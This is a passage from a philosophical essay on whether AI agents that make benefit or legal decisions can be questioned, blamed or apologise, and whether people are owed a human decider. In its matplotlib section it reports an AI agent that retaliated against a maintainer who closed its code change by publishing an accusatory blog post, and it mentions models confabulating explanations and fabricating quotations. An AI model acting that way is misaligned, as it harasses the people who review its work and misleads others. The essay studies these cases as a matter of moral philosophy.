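The political philosopher Rainer Forst gives one of the best-known defences of step 1. In *The Grounds of Critique*, Forst (2011) bases human dignity on a right to justification. Nobody may be subject to norms, rules or institutions that cannot be properly justified to that person. According to a review of his book *The Right to Justification*, this right works as a qualified veto, and everyone relevantly affected must be able to share the reasons offered.

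Forst's principle helps Ana in version B, where her real complaint is about the savings limit. But whoever made the limit or now defends it owes her that justification. Whether an official or an agent applies the limit makes no difference to its justification. One could argue that claimants could not accept an institution that decides by machine, but the principle alone does not establish that. As it stands, Forst's principle supports step 1 and fits the answerer reading.

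War is a harder test, because enemies owe each other so little. Thomas Nagel argues in *War and Massacre* (1972) that certain restrictions on how people fight have a moral basis that does not depend only on their usefulness. If some things are owed even to an enemy, whatever the advantage of withholding them, a good outcome can hardly be all that an office owes a claimant. That supports step 1, but a limit on what soldiers may do does not settle who or what may do it. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who has written on killer robots, gives a reason to care who does it. Susienka cites his view that how seriously we should take a moral claim depends partly on what the speaker has lived through. If he is right, a machine could not tell a defendant with any authority that he deserved his punishment. This argument applies better to judges than to weapons, since someone under fire is not listening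 to a moral claim from anyone. It also allows a human to make the claim on the machine's behalf, provided she believes it.

### What is left to answer for when the decision is correct

Answering for a decision means giving the reasons for it, not only admitting mistakes, and a correct decision has reasons too. So there is still something to discuss in version B, though an official might say there isn't because the agent got it right. Ana might want to check that the limit really applied to her, or to argue that it should not.

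Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, discuss a real case with a similar structure. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to crimes related to a drive-by shooting. The judge sentenced him in the maximum range after consulting COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely defendants are to offend again. Its maker had warned against using it for sentencing. Loomis would plausibly have received the same sentence without the COMPAS report. Rubel and colleagues think he was wronged, though not harmed, because he should have been able to understand how the court evaluated him and use that understanding to make his case.

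Their argument shows that a person can have a legitimate complaint even when the outcome is correct. It does not show that the decider must be human, since a human judge sentenced Loomis. He lacked information that an answerer with access to the program could in principle have given him.

The objection from correct decisions fails against step 1, but it somewhat weakens step 3 on the decider reading. In version B, the reasons that matter to Ana are the limit, her bank balance and the case for having a limit at all. A well-informed reviewer can give her all of them, and the agent's part was small. Anyone who insists that something is still missing has to agree with Tasioulas that deciding, and standing behind the decision, has value in itself.

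### Whether Ana may give up the demand

Suppose the office offers Ana a choice between an agent that will decide this afternoon and an official who will decide in six weeks, and she chooses the agent. Someone who has suffered prejudice from officials might prefer the agent even if the official were just as quick. Susienka says she would not prevent people who have faced biased treatment in the courts from having an AI judge if they want one.

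On Darwall's account this makes sense. If the office owes a human decider to Ana herself, she can presumably release it from that duty, just as she could release someone from a promise to her. Step 5 then needs the words "unless she agrees". But her agreement would have to be free, and a claimant with no money for food cannot easily refuse the quicker option. An office could push everyone toward the agent just by letting the queue for a human decider grow.

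Ana cannot waive everything at stake, however. If handing decisions to machines weakens the public's sense of responsibility, as Susienka fears, she cannot accept that loss on everyone's behalf. Many separate waivers could also remove the choice for others, even though each person gives up only her own claim. If nine claimants in ten choose the agent, the office will probably employ fewer officials, and the tenth may find that nobody has time to decide her case properly.

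### How weighty the matter must be

The argument needs a threshold, because people don't need to confront a human being over something as minor as a library fine. Susienka suggests that the argument probably covers decisions about liberty, health and relationships, and leaves the details to public debate. According to the review of Forst, he separates matters of fundamental justice, which define someone's basic standing as a person and citizen, from other matters.

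In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Tasioulas finds qualified forms of a right to a human decision in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation and in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* describes an emerging right that covers automated decisions "entailing important consequences". A decision about Ana's payment would surely qualify, because she lives on that money.

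A threshold works badly, however, for an agent that works in many small steps. Sorting the dates of a hospital stay is not weighty on its own, but in version A Ana lost her income because of it. The professor's agent declined one meeting at a time, and no single refusal was important either. A defender of the argument could apply the threshold to the result as a whole, but would then have to say which step counted as the decision.

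Step 2 has a further difficulty. Stopping a payment is clearly an exercise of power, but the power may be the office's and not the agent's, since only the office has the money and the legal authority. If the office exercises its power through the agent, step 1 requires the office to answer, and a person who speaks for it can answer. The defender must then explain why exercising power through a machine differs from exercising it through a clerk with a strict rulebook. A clerk could notice that something was wrong and refuse to go on. That is a real difference, though it counts for less if the office would dismiss her for refusing.

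An abstract on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's listing of talks, distinguishes three possible grounds for a right to a human decision: human dignity, the wish to be judged by someone who can grasp and explain moral reasons, and democratic values. The speaker warns that such a right may have consequences we did not expect. For example, the wish for a judge who grasps moral reasons would also count against an exhausted official who no longer thinks about them.

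### Sixty people

The most serious objection to the decider reading is that it can lead to more mistakes. In an invented example, an office refuses 1,000 claims a year, and 80 of the refusals are wrong when its officials decide, compared with 20 when the agent decides. If the office keeps its officials because claimants are entitled to a decider they can address, 60 more people a year will lose money they should have had.

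The agent would make 60 fewer mistakes than the officials, but this does not necessarily mean that anyone could name 60 people who would benefit. If the agent's 20 mistakes would all fall on people whom the officials also get wrong, 60 people gain from the agent and nobody loses. If there is no overlap, 80 gain and 20 lose, which is still a net gain of 60.

A defender of the decider reading has to claim that the office may let these wrong refusals happen. If she treats having a human decider as one benefit among others, she must weigh it against the errors. To prevent 60 wrong refusals, 1,000 people would give up a human decider, or about 17 people for each refusal prevented. She would have to say that giving those 17 people a human decider matters more than saving one person from wrongly losing an income, which is hard to believe when that person needs the income to pay the rent.

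She could refuse to weigh them. She might say that each claimant has a right to a human decider that the interests of others cannot override, just as courts do not abolish trials to save money, even if the money could prevent more injustice elsewhere. But the sixty also have claims on the office. In version A, Ana could ask why the office used a method it knew would go wrong four times as often. Being told that she deserved someone to complain to would not satisfy her, especially if a reviewer could have heard her complaint anyway.

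I think the strongest point on the side of accuracy is that the office can use the agent, which makes 20 errors where human deciders make 80, and still provide a human reviewer for anyone who asks. Keeping human deciders would then mean 60 more wrong refusals so that applicants could address the person who decided, instead of a person who can explain and reverse the decision. Human deciders also bring a kind of unfairness that an agent can avoid. Tasioulas cites a study of American asylum cases, allocated at random, in which one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent.

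The defender's best reply is to question the numbers. The officials' 80 errors depend on how many officials there are and how long each spends on a file, and the office chose both. The office could also use the agent to check refusals before they take effect. Suppose the agent flags 65 of the officials' 80 wrong refusals, and the officials look again and correct 50 of them. That leaves 30 errors, and a human has still decided every case. Having officials decide now means ten more wrong refusals than having the agent decide, down from sixty. This works only if the officials really do look again and the office is willing to pay them to do so.

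Fewer errors in total can also mean more errors for some people. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 claimants have recently been in hospital and that 15 of the agent's 20 mistakes fall on them, because it misreads hospital records. Officials, at their usual error rate, would get about 3 of those 40 wrong, a fifth as many. Rubel and colleagues argue that respect requires treating people in ways they could reasonably endorse, and that an unreliable system fails this test. Someone with a hospital record could hardly endorse this system. But once the office finds the pattern, it can correct the fault, and the agent's overall advantage in accuracy will then be larger than before.

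Tasioulas reports that offenders who spoke to the psychologist Mandeep Dhami preferred a human judge even though they knew a human might make more mistakes. Dhami would choose the algorithm. Tasioulas thinks the offenders have sensed something of real value, though he does not claim that it should always take priority. Their preference may justify offering them a human judge, but it is a poor reason to impose the extra risk of error on someone who cares more about getting the correct result.

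The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees on which refusals are wrong. They mostly do when the rule is a savings limit, because anyone can compare the balance with the limit. But a prison sentence, or a judgment about whether someone is a fit parent, may have several defensible outcomes and no list of correct answers from which to count 80 errors or 20. Without those counts, the argument from accuracy is weaker, and the decider's aims, and whether he can stand behind them, matter much more. The decider reading is therefore more plausible for sentencing than for Ana's savings.

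## Whether an AI agent can be questioned, blamed or forgiven

Step 4 of that argument claims that nobody can morally address a machine. This is obviously true of a ticket barrier, but less obvious for the agent that stopped Ana's payment, if that agent runs on a language model. Ana can type "Why did you stop my payment?" on the office's website and read a reply a few seconds later. The agent will respond if she objects, and will probably apologise if she swears at it.

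Defenders of step 4 must therefore hold that these exchanges lack something, however fluent they are. Questioning, blaming and forgiving require different things of whoever is addressed, so the claim could be true of some of them and not others.

### Asking the agent why

In version A, the reply to Ana might be that her record contained a three-week absence, she had sent no explanation, and the rules end a payment after two weeks of unexplained absence. Whether this reply actually explains the decision depends on where it came from.

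If the agent logged its steps at the time, an official can read the reasons there. A language model asked later writes a new text, using the file, the rules and perhaps the log. That text may give the true reason, or only one that would make sense of the outcome. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes transparent systems, whose workings a person can follow, from systems that offer an explanation after the event. The savings test in version B is transparent, since Ana can compare the two figures herself. If a language model treated a run of hospital dates as an absence, that step is not transparent.

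The philosophers Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant observe in *Find the Gap* (2024) that systems such as ChatGPT often confabulate when someone challenges them to explain their own mistakes, meaning that they give a false but plausible account without intending to deceive. The paper makes this point in passing and gives no figures, and newer models may do it less. An official could check the agent's explanation by correcting the hospital entry, running the case again several times, and seeing whether the payment still stops. If it does, the decision did not depend on the entry, whatever the agent told Ana. She cannot run this test herself.

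People are often bad at explaining themselves too. Vallor and Vierkant cite psychological research, some of it disputed, suggesting that we often don't know our real reasons and invent some when asked. They imagine a doctor who misses a diagnosis and can't work out, even in hindsight, why she read the symptoms as she did. The patient would still be right to ask her why. So the agent's unreliable account doesn't show that Ana asked the wrong party.

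A better reason for thinking so is that the doctor owes her patient an account. If an official gives Ana a false reason, she can hold that against him as well. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that ordinary speech is full of such commitments. Someone who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays, for example, owes that friend in particular the truth about it. In another of Löhr's examples, a home assistant tells a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at 8 pm, but it starts at that time in Hong Kong. The assistant promises to be more careful, but the user cannot hold anyone to the promise. Löhr rejects the usual solution of treating a chatbot as speaking for its owner. He thinks that either chatbots do not really speak or we should widen our notion of responsibility to include them, and he prefers the second option.

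The usual solution works better for Ana than for the man in Amsterdam. If the office's agent writes that her payment will resume on Friday, she can hold the office to that, even if no official has seen the message. But Kiener thinks an answer must include what good the person saw in acting as they did, and the agent cannot give her that. It can tell her what the savings limit is for, but that purpose was held by the people who set the limit, so at best the agent can accurately report their reasons.

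Even an accurate report can mislead Ana about who is responsible. Lima and colleagues argue that when a system seems to give its own reasons, people will see it as something to blame and overlook its developers. The affected person can also get part of the blame. Suppose the reply to Ana adds that her payment would have continued if she had uploaded her discharge letter. This is useful to know, but it makes the stopped payment look like her doing, although she had no control over how the agent read the dates.

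### Whether it could understand blame

Under Watson's constraint on moral address, Ana can blame the agent only if it can understand the blame. Suppose she writes, "You cut off a sick woman for being in hospital. You should be ashamed." A language-model agent may pick out the hospital stay as the relevant fact, find the misreading and restore the payment. We would normally say that a clerk who did the same had understood the complaint.

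Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks AI agents cannot be moral agents because they do not feel. Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as a human does but has no conscious experience. In *Moral zombies* (2021), Véliz imagines one that gives to charity, keeps promises and betrays friends without ever feeling pain, guilt or sympathy. She thinks algorithms already resemble such zombies in some of their functions, and that zombies cannot be moral agents either.

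Véliz imagines someone asking a moral zombie to stop standing on their foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it has responded to the reason, since it has never felt pain and has no idea what the person is talking about. In the same way, a robot may offer to carry heavy shopping, but it treats the weight of the bags only as an instruction. Like David Hume, Véliz holds that beliefs don't move anyone to act morally without feelings. She also points to psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and can discuss moral arguments, but who feel no remorse or sympathy and, in her view, cannot appreciate morality.

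Véliz wrote that you cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only programme it one way or another. That part of her case is weaker now, because Ana might well get a language-model agent to change the outcome by arguing with it. Véliz could reply that the argument affects the agent only as input, just as a corrected date would. But then her case rests almost entirely on the claim that nothing can count as a reason for a being that does not feel, and someone who rejects Hume's view of motivation need not accept that.

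Her foot example also uses only the first of Darwall's two reasons for moving. The second appeals to the authority of the person whose foot it is, which a creature that had never felt pain might conceivably recognise. The problem with the agent here is instead that nothing in its behaviour indicates that it accepts Ana's right to complain. It rechecks her file when she complains because the office set it up to do so, and it would presumably ignore her complaints if it had been set up to ignore them.

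Véliz considers the objection that acting like a moral agent is all there is to being one. She replies first that rules are poor substitutes for moral judgment. An algorithm whose rule was never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. This example fits a system that follows written rules better than it fits a language model, which can usually handle such a case. Her second reply, which she thinks is more important, is that if we treat algorithms as responsible, the people who design and use them will escape blame. That is a serious danger, but by Darwall's standard it is the wrong kind of reason, because it gives us grounds to wish that algorithms were not moral agents without showing that they aren't.

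Vallor and Vierkant think the difficulty is that an automated system has nothing to lose. They adopt the view that being responsible is a skill, like mountain biking, which people keep up through one another's reactions. Blame is part of the training, and it works because it can hurt. Someone who has abused her power faces shame, guilt and exclusion, which give her a motive to change. When a patient confronts the doctor who missed the diagnosis, her reputation, confidence, income and professional status are at stake. Vallor and Vierkant compare her with an automated system that makes the same mistake, while a professional who never meets patients checks samples of its results. Engineers can improve the system's behaviour without its learning anything from being blamed, just as we can steer an asteroid away from the Earth without making it responsible.

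They add that the people around such a system are often nearly as hard to reach. Many teams in several organisations each contribute a little, and none deals with the patient directly, as the doctor does. This part of the problem comes from how organisations divide the work, which they can change.

Darwall's objection to defending blame by its usefulness applies to Vallor and Vierkant's account, and Talbert's examples of dead and hardened wrongdoers are also awkward for it. Vallor and Vierkant could answer that reproach could once have reached the dead wrongdoer, and that even the hardened wrongdoer belongs to a kind of being that can feel ashamed. Neither would be true of an AI agent that has no feelings. This answer seems right, but it moves their view closer to Véliz's, because it requires that blame could matter to the one who receives it, whether or not it does any good.

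Ana's anger may have a point even if the agent is the wrong target. If the agent mistakes hospital stays for absences, perhaps nobody tested it on claimants who go into hospital. That would be an odd oversight for a disability payment, and on Smith's view people can be answerable for it.

### What a generated apology lacks

Ana will almost certainly get an apology if she complains to the agent. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research from 2020 to 2023 on apologies by robots and chatbots. It first identifies twelve components of a human apology in the literature, and illustrates them with a waiter who looks at his phone and spills coffee over a customer's book.

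The waiter can put nine of the twelve elements of an apology into words. He can say sorry, accept the blame, acknowledge the damage, explain how it happened, admit that he was irresponsible, express regret, promise to put his phone away, offer a new book and ask for forgiveness. The other three are behaviours, namely listening to the customer, showing concern for her and then doing what he promised. Harland and colleagues say that most apologies contain only some of the twelve.

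A language model can write all nine for Ana. It can also keep some of the promises, since an agent with the necessary permissions could restore her payment and send the arrears. Reform is harder, because the agent may write that it will not misread a hospital record again, but unless it can apply the correction to later cases, someone must change its instructions or the model. Harland and colleagues say that to apologise, a system must attribute the fault to its own behaviour, explain the cause and adapt what it does in future. It must also detect the failure if no user reports it. Engineers could conceivably build all of this.

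But Harland and colleagues also think that an apologiser must be a suitable bearer of blame. It must have caused the harm and be accountable for it, which they think requires it to understand and control its actions. They refer readers to other work for the details of that condition, which is the one in dispute here. They also admit that they cannot say precisely what regret amounts to in an apology, although one author they cite considers it essential. If the waiter says he feels awful but feels nothing, his apology is insincere, and the customer can reproach him for that too. If the agent has no feelings and writes "I feel awful", the statement is equally false, but Ana cannot reproach the agent for hiding its indifference.

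Much of the research in the review is about whether apologies work. They can soothe people and restore some trust, though in one study people liked a robot again after it apologized but still thought it somewhat less intelligent than before. Whether an apology works may be all anyone needs to know when the robot makes coffee. In Ana's case, an effective apology could be worse than a clumsy one, because she might feel better and drop her complaint while the agent kept misreading other people's hospital stays.

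The difficulty is greatest with forgiveness, which, as Strawson describes it, needs a wrongdoer with an attitude to repudiate. If the agent had neither ill will nor indifference towards Ana, it has no such attitude. She can stop being angry with it, as people stop being angry with a car that will not start, but this is not forgiveness. The people who never thought about hospital stays did have an attitude they could repudiate. One of them could even send Ana the agent's draft if he meant what was in it, as ministers send letters that their staff have written.

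### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent wronged Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement in response to a task labelled "Good first issue". The account appeared to belong to an agent running on OpenClaw, software for setting up one's own AI agents. Shambaugh closed the request, which he calls routine in his first post about the affair, quoted by jmason.ie (2026). PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* explains that the task was open only to human contributors. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

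In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he refused the agent's change because the project requires human involvement in new code, to spare its volunteers, and because he had written up the task so that a beginner could learn from it. Describing the improvement had taken him longer than making it would have. The maintainers later decided that the change was too fragile to be worth making. A human beginner might have been annoyed by the refusal but could have understood Shambaugh's reasons and perhaps accepted them.

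The agent's post had the form of moral address, with a machine accusing a person, and readers responded to it as an accusation. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. One commenter told him he was fighting with a piece of software and there was no one there. Another replied that the damage could still be real.

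Shambaugh could have asked the agent to take the post down, and it might have done so. He could also have asked it for an explanation or an apology and received some text. The blogger Matt writes in *Misaligned PRs* that the agent later apologised. Shambaugh does not mention this in his follow-up post, written a few days into the affair, but he does report that the agent was still active and that nobody had come forward as its owner.

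The owner was the person who could have met his demands. Shambaugh did not know whether someone had told the agent to attack him or it had done so without instructions. OpenClaw agents have a "soul" file that describes their personality, and both the owner and the agent can edit it. He suggests that the agent may have started with harmless instructions to be helpful and to have opinions, and then treated his refusal as an attack on its purpose. He thinks it makes little difference which happened, because either way people can now face harassment that they cannot trace. He may be right about that danger, but the difference matters a great deal for blame, since an owner who ordered the attack acted from malice, while one who let an agent loose and stopped watching was careless. Shambaugh could reasonably demand to know which it was, but at first he had nobody to ask. A later post on his blog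 is titled *The Operator Came Forward*.

In the same week, the technology site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed to Shambaugh several sentences he had never written. He guessed that the journalists had used an AI tool that invented the quotations when it could not open his blog. He publicly asked the site for a correction and an explanation. It withdrew the article and admitted in a brief statement that the quotations were AI fabrications. Software had produced false statements about him in both cases, but this time he knew which publisher to address, and it responded. Ana also knows whom to address, because she knows which office stopped her payment.

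### Answerable without being accountable

Defenders of machine answerability do not usually claim that a machine can feel guilty. Kropf argues in *Should Care Robots Answer?* that care robots can be answerable without being accountable in the human sense. He separates two sides of an answer: the reasons and justifications of whoever acted, and how comprehensible and morally good the explanation is. He thinks that people in care may be entitled to demand explanations from robots, but concedes that today's robots can be sincere only in a minimal sense.

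Suppose a care robot refuses to bring a patient another painkiller. She asks why, and it tells her that she took the last one two hours ago and can safely take another in two more. The machine that refused her has given her an explanation that she can understand and that bears on her interests. She was right to ask the robot, and she did not need to wait for a nurse to tell her the same thing. Kropf's view fits such exchanges well. Ana's question about the three-week absence is often of this kind too.

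Even if a patient is entitled to an explanation from a care robot, it is less clear that the robot owes it to her. Patients are also entitled to a leaflet with their medicine, but the duty to provide it belongs to the manufacturer and the pharmacist, not the leaflet. The patient may likewise have a claim on the care home to provide robots that explain themselves. If so, the home meets its duty through the robot, and a patient who gets a nonsensical explanation should complain to the home.

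Other philosophers go further and define moral agency by what a system does. According to Véliz, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders count an artificial system as morally accountable if it is the source of an action that causes moral good or evil, but reserve responsibility for beings with the right intentions. Vallor and Vierkant describe a similar proposal by Gogoshin, for whom the ability to behave reliably according to moral norms is enough for responsible agency and membership of the moral community. These definitions are practical because they let an office test its agent and avoid questions about consciousness that nobody can settle.

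They also remove much of what Ana wanted. If an agent is accountable simply because it caused her loss, then calling it accountable adds nothing to what she learned from the log. Vallor and Vierkant object to Gogoshin that responsibility practices aim to develop agents who understand moral reasons, while a machine behaves well only because its designers, users and regulators understand them. A functionalist might reply that children behave well because of their parents, but we expect children eventually to question what their parents taught them and hold themselves to the parts they accept. Whether a machine could do this is a question about future systems, and Véliz's reasons for doubting it differ from Vallor and Vierkant's.

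### A machine that met Darwall's conditions

If engineers built an agent that could recognise Ana's authority to make a demand, comply for that reason and hold itself responsible if it failed, then on Darwall's account she could address it as she would an official. Step 4 would be false of this agent, and the decider reading would no longer give grounds for objecting to its use. Véliz would also require it to be able to feel, and Vallor and Vierkant would require it to have something at stake.

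The office would lose much of its freedom, however. Darwall argues that anyone competent to answer demands also has the authority to make them. An agent that could answer for its decisions could therefore demand reasons from the office, and perhaps from Ana. Véliz notes that we modify or end algorithms without asking their permission because they have no values of their own, and that if AIs were moral agents we would presumably have to treat them as such. The office might then be unable to rewrite its agent's goals overnight or switch it off to save money, which would make the agent more like a new employee.

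It would also be hard to know whether such an agent existed. Language models learn from human writing, which contains many apologies and confessions, so sounding remorseful is little evidence that an agent feels remorse. Susienka worries that people who grow attached to chatbots will believe they have found recognition where there is none. Véliz admits that she cannot prove that algorithms, or rocks, feel nothing, but she places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that algorithms do feel. That seems fair for now, though it means we might wrong the first machine that did feel something.

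Susienka also asks whether, even if an AI agent could bear the moral weight of a decision, we should give the responsibility to something that lacks the obligations humans have to one another. But the doctors and judges in her examples get their duties by taking on a role. A judge who moves to a new town owes its defendants a fair hearing from her first day. If an agent could understand a duty and hold itself to it, it is hard to see why the office could not appoint it to a role in the same way.

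Susienka's reply is stronger when she turns to what people owe one another as citizens and as beings who can fall ill, lose their income and need help. An agent that met all of Darwall's conditions might still never need a disability payment. Ana could demand an answer from it and get one, but the answer would not come from someone who might one day be in her place. How much that matters is unclear. A wealthy official with a secure pension may not expect to be in her place either, and she would still regard him as someone who could answer her.

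## Human deciders who cannot be questioned

Ana could at least put her question to that wealthy official. A defendant convicted by an English jury cannot question the jurors, who deliberate in private and give no reasons. Most people don't think this insults the defendant. If they are right, the decider reading seems too broad, since it would condemn juries as well as machines. The same difficulty arises with anonymous peer reviewers, lotteries for scarce places, and fixed penalties that nobody reviews before they are issued.

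### Four answers and twenty years

In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights considered what a convicted person must be able to understand. Richard Taxquet stood trial in Liège with seven others for the murder of a Belgian politician and the attempted murder of the politician's partner. After more than two months, the presiding judge put 32 questions to the jury, four of them about Taxquet. For each offence, they asked whether he was guilty through any of several forms of participation and whether the offence was premeditated. The jury answered "yes" to all four, and the court sentenced him to twenty years in prison.

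The jurors found the defendant guilty. His lawyers could address them during the trial, but nobody could question them afterwards, and he could appeal only on points of law.

The Court held that juries need not give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict, as a safeguard against arbitrary power. The judge can make this possible by giving the jurors directions or putting precise questions to them, and a higher court can do so by hearing an appeal. In the earlier trial of Maurice Papon in France, the jury had answered 768 questions, and the Court thought their precision made up for the missing reasons. The four questions about Taxquet had the same wording for every defendant, and the indictment did not indicate which evidence the prosecution could use against him. He could not work out, for example, why the jury had found premeditation, or why it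 thought two of his co-defendants had played only a limited part. The Court unanimously found that his trial had been unfair.

So Taxquet was entitled to understand the verdict, but not to speak with a juror. If Ana's letter says only that her payment has ended under the rules, it is about as informative as the four answers in his case. If it says which three weeks the office counted as an unexplained absence, she knows what to dispute. The judgment concerns criminal trials, and courts need not apply it to a benefits office. But an agent that logged its steps could probably meet the same standard more easily than a jury.

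The Court was more lenient in *Case of Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016). According to a summary on Lexploria, a legal research service, a woman who had admitted the acts complained that she could not understand why the jury had held her responsible despite the psychiatric evidence. A first panel thought she could gather the reasons from the questions to the jury, the sentencing judgment and the later judgment on her appeal. The Grand Chamber also found no violation, though seven judges dissented. Her explanation could therefore come partly from people who had not decided whether she was guilty, which fits the answerer reading.

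After an earlier ruling in Taxquet's case, Belgium passed a law under which judges and jurors together state the main reasons for a conviction. In Norway, the Supreme Court told judges to state the reasons without the jurors in exceptional cases. Sverre Erik Jebens, one of the judges in Taxquet's case, doubted that either practice reflected what the jurors thought, since the judges had not taken part in their deliberations. His doubt is most convincing about Norway, where the judges would have to guess at the jurors' reasons, just as an official without a log would have to guess at the reasons for an agent's decision.

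Taxquet's conviction seems disrespectful, although twelve human beings decided it. A well-run jury trial mostly doesn't, although the defendant cannot question the jurors. Perhaps that is only because people are used to juries. The Irish government asked the Court how a system that had worked for centuries could now breach the Convention, but an old practice can still be a bad one. A journal abstract reprinted on the ECHR Blog (2011) suggests that some remarks in the judgment could threaten juries that give no reasons. A defender of the decider reading could consistently welcome that and say that jurors should explain themselves, but the reading would then be much more radical than an objection to machines.

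### Referees, lotteries and speed cameras

A journal editor usually decides whether to publish a paper after reading reports by anonymous referees. A rejected author typically sees the referees' reasons but not their names, whereas Taxquet had seen the jurors but not their reasons. She can complain to the editor, and sometimes reply to a referee through him. Anonymity doesn't seem disrespectful to her, and it lets a junior scholar criticise a senior one frankly. Authors are more often angry that a referee plainly hasn't read the paper than that the referee is anonymous.

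Suppose an author receives two anonymous peer reviews that make the same sensible criticisms, one by a colleague in her field and one by a language model. She cannot question either reviewer, but the editor will discuss either review with her. If the language model's review still seems worse, the reason might be that she expected a colleague to read her work. It cannot be that she is unable to question the reviewer.

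Lotteries are stranger, because nobody examines the case at all. Suppose a school has 30 places left for 120 children with equal claims, and draws names. Parents can ask the school whether their child's name was in the draw, why it used a draw, and why it has so few places. They can't sensibly ask why the neighbours' child won, because there is no reason to give. Most people would think this a respectful way to choose, since it treats equal claims as equal. Yet the decider reading, applied literally, implies that the school has failed every family, because the draw settles who gets in and nobody can question a draw.

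But a lottery is respectful only when nothing about the applicants should decide the outcome. If the benefits office drew lots to decide who kept a disability payment, Ana could rightly object that it had ignored that she needs the money and qualifies for it.

A speeding penalty doesn't involve an individual judgement either, at least in the simplest case. A camera records a car at 58 in a 50 zone, and the owner gets a standard fine that lawmakers set in advance for anyone who drives that fast. The owner can ask those lawmakers or their successors to defend the limit, and can ask the authority, and in many countries a court, to check the reading or the number plate. None of this seems disrespectful, and some drivers may prefer it to a police officer choosing whom to stop.

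If the driver was rushing an injured child to hospital, it would seem callous that nobody would listen to his plea. A human clerk with the same rule and no power to make exceptions would be just as callous, so the driver's complaint is that the rule has no exceptions, not that a camera applied it.

### Two defences of the jury

A defender of the decider reading may say that jurors could answer the defendant, and that only the rules on secrecy prevent it. If Parliament repealed those rules, he could ask a juror why she convicted him, but no change in the law would enable a ticket barrier to answer. There are also good reasons to protect jurors. The Irish government pointed out in Taxquet's case that secrecy lets them discuss the evidence frankly.

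This does show that jurors differ from machines, but the defendant gains nothing afterwards from a juror's ability to answer questions he may not ask her. If that ability were enough, an official whom Ana was forbidden to contact would satisfy the decider reading.

The defender has to explain why the ability matters even when the affected person never gets an answer. The best explanation is probably that it affects how the juror decides. During the trial, defence counsel speaks to her on the defendant's behalf. She can't reply, but she can take what she hears as his claim on her, and she can later feel guilty if she ignored it. So the jury system allows moral address before the verdict but prevents it afterwards. On this view, what matters is that the decider listened as someone who could be at fault for not listening, which is closer to Susienka's idea of bearing the moral weight than to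 a right to ask questions.

Jurors could also become defendants themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, call this role-reversibility. A juror who convicts someone of theft this year could face another jury next year, under the same law. Her task therefore has a "there but for the grace of god" quality, and the verdict is a form of self-rule, because citizens are applying a law that binds them all. They don't claim that juries arose for this reason, but they think it explains some of the jury's main features and is among the best reasons to keep it. In their view, the law will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants.

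They later defended the idea as a reason of duty that would hold even if machines became better than people in every measurable way. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that being able to imagine oneself in the other person's place makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Jury secrecy may also make mercy easier, because jurors who need not explain themselves can acquit a man out of pity despite strong evidence against him. But the argument does little for Ana in version B, because an official bound by the savings limit can't show her mercy either unless the office allows exceptions.

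Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply to them leads him to warn more generally that a new technology may separate an ideal about the form of government from the good results it has long tended to bring, so we should examine each of them. His point has force if role-reversibility is meant to make judges careful. But many jurors know that they will almost certainly never face a murder charge, and the bare possibility can't make them much more careful. If role-reversibility still matters, it must be because the people in the jury box and the dock are subject to the same law as equals, and a careful machine wouldn't replace that equality.

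So the idea still holds, at least for criminal trials, but it supports the decider reading only indirectly. It is a reason to want a fellow citizen to decide, even if the defendant can never question her. It also fits referees, who submit papers of their own. It is weaker for benefits decisions, where a well-off official may apply the rules for benefits he will never need.

### Whether human deciders are any clearer

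Someone who thinks the decider reading is unfair to machines might extend the objection from juries to all human deciders. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that people expect more openness from algorithms than humans can offer. Judges give reasons, but those reasons may conceal influences they are hardly aware of, and higher courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of an algorithm's decisions should meet the standard people expect from one another, for example by showing which factors counted most, without fully describing its inner workings. Three experiments in Bonezzi (2022) suggest that people do demand less transparency from human deciders than from algorithms.

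The philosopher Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that human minds are obscure but thinks we know roughly what to look for, because human prejudices are fairly stable and similar from one person to another. AI systems differ widely and change quickly, and a new one may discriminate in a way nobody has seen before while offering plausible reasons for each decision. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in certain situations.

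Hill may overstate how uniform people are, given how widely the American asylum judges differed. Even if he is right, his argument supports testing and inspecting agents more thoroughly, but it doesn't show that Ana must be able to address the decider. He concedes that an AI system with the stability, slow development and predictability of human minds might not need a higher standard. Yet a defendant might predict a jury quite well and still be unable to ask it anything. Zerilli and colleagues' argument has a similar limit, since the patient could still reproach the doctor who missed her diagnosis.

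### Which steps of an agent's work are judgements

An agent can resemble a speed camera at one step and a juror at the next. In version B, the agent compares Ana's savings with a limit. The people who set the limit meant it to end payments to anyone with savings like hers, so they can defend both the rule and its result in her case. If Ana objects to that decision because a machine made it, she should probably object to speed cameras too.

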